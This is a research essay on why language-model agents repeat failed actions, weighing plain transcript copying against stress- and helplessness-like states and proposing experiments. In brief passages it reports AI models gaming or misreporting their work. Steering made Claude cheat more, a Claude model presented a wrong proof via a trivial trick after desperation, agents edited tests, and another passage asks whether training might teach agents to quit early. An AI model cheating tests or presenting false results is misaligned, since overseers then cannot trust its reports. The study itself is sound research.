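Of the changes described here, this one has the clearest evidence of a wider search, since the agent visited about two more places per run. Success also rose, after exploration had begun to widen. After a longer training run, the agent solved 94.0% of household tasks, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO, the earlier training method whose agent spent nearly half its steps repeating actions.

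Fewer repeats can't fully explain such gains. In a simulated online shop, success was 78.3% with the new method and 65.0% with GiGPO, but repeated steps fell only from 43.3% to 40.8%. The two methods also use different training algorithms, which could account for part of the difference.

The penalty may not transfer easily to programming. The household simulator describes the same situation in the same words, but a test program that reports its running time prints different text on every run, so rerunning it would never trigger the penalty. If researchers masked such details, the penalty would also apply to a sensible rerun after an edit that fixed something the test doesn't check. Where an agent can declare itself finished, the penalty would make stopping early more attractive, so researchers would have to check that training had not taught the agent to give up instead of repeating itself.

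The penalty depends only on the text of the observations, so it would give the same training signal to a model with no distress-like state. Its success doesn't rule out a role for such a state, because an agent trained to find things better also fails less often. Probing both copies of the model on the same transcript of failures would show whether the training changed the state as well as how the agent searches.

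## What the psychological analogies predict beyond plain repetition

To distinguish the psychological accounts from plain repetition, researchers need cases where the two explanations predict different behaviour. They first have to work out what plain repetition predicts, because results that repetition alone would produce are not evidence of stress or helplessness.

### A forecast without emotions

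Suppose an agent has tried an action and failed. A regression, a formula whose weights a program fits to past runs, can forecast the probability $p$ that the agent's next action repeats the failed one:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1\ln(1+c) + b_2 d + b_3\ln L + b_4 T + b_5 a$$

The left side is the log-odds of a repeat. On the right, $c$ is the number of copies of the action in the transcript, $d$ is the task's difficulty (the share of separate runs in which the same agent failed), $L$ is the transcript's length and $T$ is the temperature. The last term, $a$, is the log-odds the model assigned to the action before first trying it. It stands for the preferences the model learned in training.

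The formula simplifies in two ways. It adds a temperature term to the log-odds between two options, whereas temperature divides them, so the formula holds only over a narrow range of temperatures. It also uses the same $b_1$ for every action, but copies seem to make unlikely actions more likely and likely ones less likely, as Gumaan found in the follow-up study *Feedback That Backfires in Games*. A fuller version would let $b_1$ depend on $a$.

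To test the psychological accounts, a researcher adds the term $b_6 s$ to the formula, where $s$ is a probe's reading of a distress-like state just before the action, in standard deviations. Nobody seems to have fitted this formula to failing agents. The closest figure comes from Jhaveri and colleagues, who found that a reading one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.27 higher log-odds of rule-breaking. If the same relationship held for repeated actions, a rise of 1.2 standard deviations, about what seven rejections caused in Gemma, would raise the chance of repeating the rounding edit from 30% to 37%.

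The extra term is worth keeping if it lowers the log loss, the average of $-\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$. For this prediction, adding the term lowers the loss from 1.20 to 0.99 if the agent repeats the edit and raises it from 0.36 to 0.46 if it doesn't. So the state improves the forecasts only if high readings precede repeats more often than the other terms predict.

### Forecasts on unseen tasks

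A forecaster of agent failure can score well by knowing only how hard each task is. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, describe two repairs to Django, a framework for building websites, that one agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A forecaster that ignores what happens in each run and simply assigns it the task's failure rate would have an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Within either task, this forecaster also scores exactly 0.5, because it rates all ten runs alike.

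The same trick scored 0.945 on 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models, but again scored 0.5 when it compared only runs of the same model on the same task.

A distress probe could likewise appear to work while tracking only task difficulty or run length. Probes for failure, though not for distress, show how easily this can happen. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that a probe of Qwen-2.5-7B's internal activity predicted eventual failure in TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects, with an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task, their probes of two coding models averaged only about 0.51, close to chance. For one of these models, three simple measures of the run's length so far predicted failure across tasks better than the probe did.

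A fair test therefore splits the tasks into, say, five groups, fits the regression with and without $s$ on four, and forecasts the fifth, estimating each new task's difficulty from separate pilot runs. The readings should come from a fixed step, such as step 10, rather than a quarter of the way through, because nobody knows during a run how long it will last. In the researchers' rebuild of one published monitor, readings at the quarter mark gave an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.57 at a fixed step covering about as many turns.

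Measuring a distress-like state would probably improve predictions only slightly. In 6,727 runs by 17 models, predicting failure from the same model's failure rate in its other runs of the task gave an AUROC of 0.894. Adding measurements from the current run raised it to 0.923 and cut the log loss from 0.350 to 0.340. In the rounding example, a distress-like state with a weight of 0.27 would cut the log loss by a similar amount, about 0.008 from a starting loss of 0.61. Distinguishing that gain from chance would take roughly 500 independent observations. Strong agents may be the hardest to test, because measurements from the current run predicted the outcome well for the weakest of the 17 models (AUROC 0.83 within a task) but no better than chance for the two strongest.

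### Six cases in which the forecasts differ

The psychological column below combines stress, which should make an agent try fewer kinds of action, with learned helplessness, which should make it stop early.

| Case | Plain repetition | Stress or helplessness | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failed action's words removed, the news of failure kept | Far fewer repeats | Little change, since the agent still knows it failed | Repeats became much less likely in small models |
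| Harsh instead of neutral feedback, with the same information | No change | Fewer kinds of action after harsh feedback | None on kinds of action |
| Failures the agent can't control instead of ones it can | No change, if the transcripts otherwise match | Earlier quitting without control | None within a run |
| A new, unrelated task after failures | Normal effort | Less effort | Gemma repaired arithmetic errors as often as before |
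| The state steered, the transcript unchanged | No more change than a random pattern causes | Narrower search or earlier quitting | More cheating in Claude, no specific effect in Gemma |
| The same failures credited to another agent | As many repeats | Less narrowing than after its own failures | None |

The first case is the only one with direct measurements of repetition, and they favour plain repetition. Gumaan also left the failed call in the transcript and changed its result from a failure to an invented success. If news of the failure drove the repetition, this change should have greatly reduced it. But averaged over the six models, the failure message made the call only 0.8 nats more likely than the success message did, while the whole record added 12 to 24 nats. These models may, however, be too small to have anything like a stress response.

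Neutral feedback that differs from harsh feedback only in tone is difficult to write. Soligo and colleagues used impossible puzzles with neutral rejections that asked the model to try again and aggressive ones such as "WRONG! This is pathetic." The request to try again could change how long an agent persists, regardless of how the tone affects the agent's state.

Control is also difficult to isolate because two agents with identical transcripts and weights have the same probabilities for their next action, so a difference in control has to appear in the text. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* suggests how to keep that difference small. In its second experiment, both copies of a model trained on the same answers in the same order and received equally many rewards, but only one copy's rewards followed a particular answer. A transcript version would keep the actions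 and the number of errors the same and change only which actions the successes follow.

When researchers attribute the failures to another agent, the failed calls have to stay in the same place in the transcript. Wan and colleagues found that models attend strongly to their own earlier replies, so moving the calls into a user's message could weaken copying. Adding one sentence that says the agent is taking over from a colleague would be enough to attribute the failures to someone else. The psychological prediction is less firm here than in the other cases, because the emotion vectors in Claude respond to other people's situations as well as to the model's own. A state of that kind might therefore arise whether the failures are the model's own or another agent's.

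#### Emotion or situation

Steering leaves the text unchanged, so it gives the cleanest comparison, but it is unclear what the vectors represent. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that they may track an agent's situation, such as running out of options, and resemble emotions only because people describe such situations in emotional words.

One of Peiris's examples comes from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had to prove an unprovable statement. The "desperate" vector rose during honest attempts, fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when it doubted the trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors grew stronger as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris argues that satisfaction makes little sense when nothing has been achieved, but that the situation had changed because the model now had a path to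 follow. But a person who believed the trick would feel satisfied too, so the episode fits both the emotional and the situational reading.

Another finding in the same report fits a simple stress analogy less well. Steering towards positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, and steering towards negative ones made it take fewer. Negative emotions seemed to make it stop and think. Elsewhere in the report, desperation came before cheating, so a forecast that treats distress as a single quantity would be wrong in one of the two settings.

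If Peiris is right, $s$ could improve the regression just by tracking the number of options left, without being anything like an emotion. A researcher could check this in a world like Park and colleagues' hidden map, where the number of known but unvisited cells is available at every step. If the probe adds nothing once the regression includes that number, the result can be explained without distress.

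### An experiment on words and tone

One experiment can cover the first two cases in the table and test the regression. It varies whether the agent sees the words of its failed actions and whether the feedback is harsh.

The researchers choose 60 repair tasks on which the agent sometimes fails five times in a row and which some other system has solved, so a workable action exists. For each task they save one run just after the fifth failure, including the state of the computer, so every condition starts from the same mistakes, all made by the agent itself. They rewrite the five failed steps in four ways and let the agent continue from each version six times, for ten steps each time, at temperature 1, which gives 360 runs per condition.

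In the shop repair, one version includes the rounding edit word for word, and another includes only a note that attempt 5 changed the rounding. The neutral feedback reads "Expected 107.00, got 106.99. This was attempt number five." The harsh feedback has the same two numbers and adds an insult of the same length.

The table gives invented repeat rates for three possible results.

| Condition | Plain repetition | A state that adds to copying | A state that works through copying |
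|---|---|---|---|
| Words in view, neutral | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Words in view, harsh | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Words removed, neutral | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Words removed, harsh | 10% | 15% | 10% |

The rises from 30% to 40% and from 10% to 15% are about equal in log-odds, so both fit a single value of $b_6$.

#### What to measure

The main outcome is whether the agent repeats any of its five failed actions within the ten steps, ignoring differences in formatting. The harness checks this against its own log, since two of the conditions remove the words from the transcript. The researchers also record how many kinds of action the agent takes, the entropy of those kinds, whether it opens a file it hasn't read, and whether it stops while a workable action remains. They count cheating, such as editing the test, separately because it would otherwise look like a wider search.

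The researchers read the probe at the end of the rewritten transcript, before the agent writes anything new, to check whether the harsh tone changed the state. Shah's insults raised Gemma's expressed frustration no more than plain rejections did, so this check could easily fail. If it does, a null result for tone is not evidence about the state, and the researchers need another way to change it, such as steering.

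Two more conditions are controls. In one, the five earlier steps succeed and the transcript is just as long, which isolates the effect of length. In the other, the feedback is neutral and the transcript contains a harsh message to someone else, such as a customer's complaint about a late parcel. If that message changes the agent's actions as much as an insult about its own work does, unpleasant text is enough to cause the change and the failures don't matter. The six conditions need 2,160 runs.

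#### How many runs

To detect a rise in repeats from $p_1 = 0.3$ to $p_2 = 0.4$ with 80% power at the 5% level, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.45}{0.01} \approx 350$$

runs. The 18 games per condition that Ho and colleagues played would reliably reveal only a rise from 30% to about 70%. Smaller effects cost much more. The rise from 30% to 37% that the Gemma figures suggest takes about 700 runs per condition, and so does telling the last two columns of the table apart. For a strong agent that repeats itself in only 3% of runs, detecting a rise to 5% takes about 1,500.

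The formula assumes independent runs, but runs of the same task resemble one another. Differences in difficulty largely cancel out here because every condition uses the same 60 starting points, but they would not if each condition had its own tasks. Among Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' 17 models, differences between model-task combinations accounted for about 70% of the variation in success. With clustering that strong, 360 runs on 60 tasks would provide as much information as 80 independent runs. The confidence intervals should also resample whole tasks, as Gumaan's do.

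#### What would count against each account

The plain-repetition explanation would be in doubt if harsh feedback raised repeats by about ten points, or clearly reduced the number of kinds of action, while the complaint about the parcel did neither. The case against it would be stronger if the probe reading also improved forecasts on tasks not used in the fitting.

The stress analogy would be hard to defend if harsh feedback raised the probe reading by a full standard deviation without changing the agent's behavior. Pooling the two versions of the record gives 720 runs for each tone, enough to measure the difference in repeats to within about five percentage points. If the experiment found no difference, it could rule out a ten-point effect but not a three-point one. If harsh feedback made agents repeat themselves less, that would count against narrowed attention and threat rigidity but fit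 Carver and Scheier's theory, so the researchers have to say in advance which theory they are testing.

A follow-up would leave the neutral transcripts unchanged and steer the distress state up, steer it down, or add a random pattern of the same size. A clear difference between the effects of the distress pattern and the random one would show that the state can change what the agent tries. This experiment would provide little evidence about helplessness, because testing for that requires the yoked design.

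### What the analogies are for

#### A state could act through copying

Distress can help cause repetition even if it adds little to a regression's forecasts. Suppose that each copy of a failed edit raises the agent's distress, and distress makes it copy more. A regression that already includes the number of copies will then forecast almost as well without distress. The first link, from copying to distress, is plausible because hiding Gemma's earlier responses removed more than half of the rise in its frustration.

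If the probe reading doesn't improve the forecasts, that would show only that it isn't needed for prediction. To test whether the state causes repeats, researchers have to change it while keeping the transcript the same. The last column of the invented results shows why the two factors belong in one experiment. A state that works only through copying would raise repeats only when the words are in view.

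#### Imitation without a state

A model might also act stressed because it has read how stressed people act. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* treats this as the most serious rival explanation and proposes a check. Researchers give at least two models from other companies the text meant to cause the state, then ask them to predict what a person would do after reading it and what a model would do. If the predictions match the experiment's result, the experiment can't show whether the tested model was in that state or was only continuing familiar text.

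The paper tries this on a study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after stories of traumatic events and fell again after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other companies predicted the direction and size of both changes. The paper also reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced similar states in them, and none had tested for this explanation.

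The same check works for the harsh feedback. If other models predict that an insulted agent will repeat itself, and it does, the result is not evidence of an inner state, but copying still doesn't predict it. Research on stressed people would then be a useful guide to how agents behave, because the agents learned from descriptions of such people. Imitation is therefore a separate explanation that shares most of its predictions with the psychological ones.

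Steering the model while leaving its transcript unchanged separates the two better, because a change in behavior can't then come from a change in the text. But researchers usually compute the steering pattern from stories about the emotion, so it may make the model act like a character it learned from fiction. They could test for this by asking a fresh copy of the model, with no failures in its transcript, to play a frustrated programmer and checking whether it repeats itself.

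One result from Gemma hints that more than imitation is involved. Probe readings predicted rule-breaking after repeated rejection, but the frustration visible in the model's wording did not. A model that only imitated the style of frustrated writers should not show this difference. The probes may instead have picked up how hopeless the task looked, as Peiris's interpretation would suggest.

#### A label without a forecast

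A psychological analogy can suggest useful experiments even if it never improves a forecast. Without the idea of learned helplessness, few people would think of giving two agents the same failures and letting only one of them control when the failures end. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that a welfare-like state exists in a model only to the extent that it helps to explain and predict behaviour, which makes an improved forecast a condition for using the term. That standard seems right for claims about which states an agent has, but it is too strict for deciding which experiments to run.

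Psychological labels can mislead when people use them to choose remedies. Gemma expressed more negative feeling after Jhaveri and colleagues put 32 examples of calm replies to complaints about failure into its context, although this seems a sensible way to calm a frustrated model. This result would not be expected from copying either, since a model that copied the replies should have become calmer.

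The most useful analogy for an agent that repeats itself may be compulsion rather than stress. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder sometimes keep repeating a response after its reward has become worthless. One theory is that they know too little about which response brings which result, and another is that long practice has made the response a habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* describes how to tell the two theories apart in a trained agent by comparing brief with long practice before the reward loses its value.

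In a version for transcripts, the shop agent would use one command successfully either 3 or 30 times and then be told that nobody needs the result any more. If it kept using the command more often after 30 successes than after 3, that would fit the habit theory, but copying from the transcript would produce the same pattern. If it kept using the command equally often in both cases, that would fit the theory of weak knowledge and would be harder to explain by copying.
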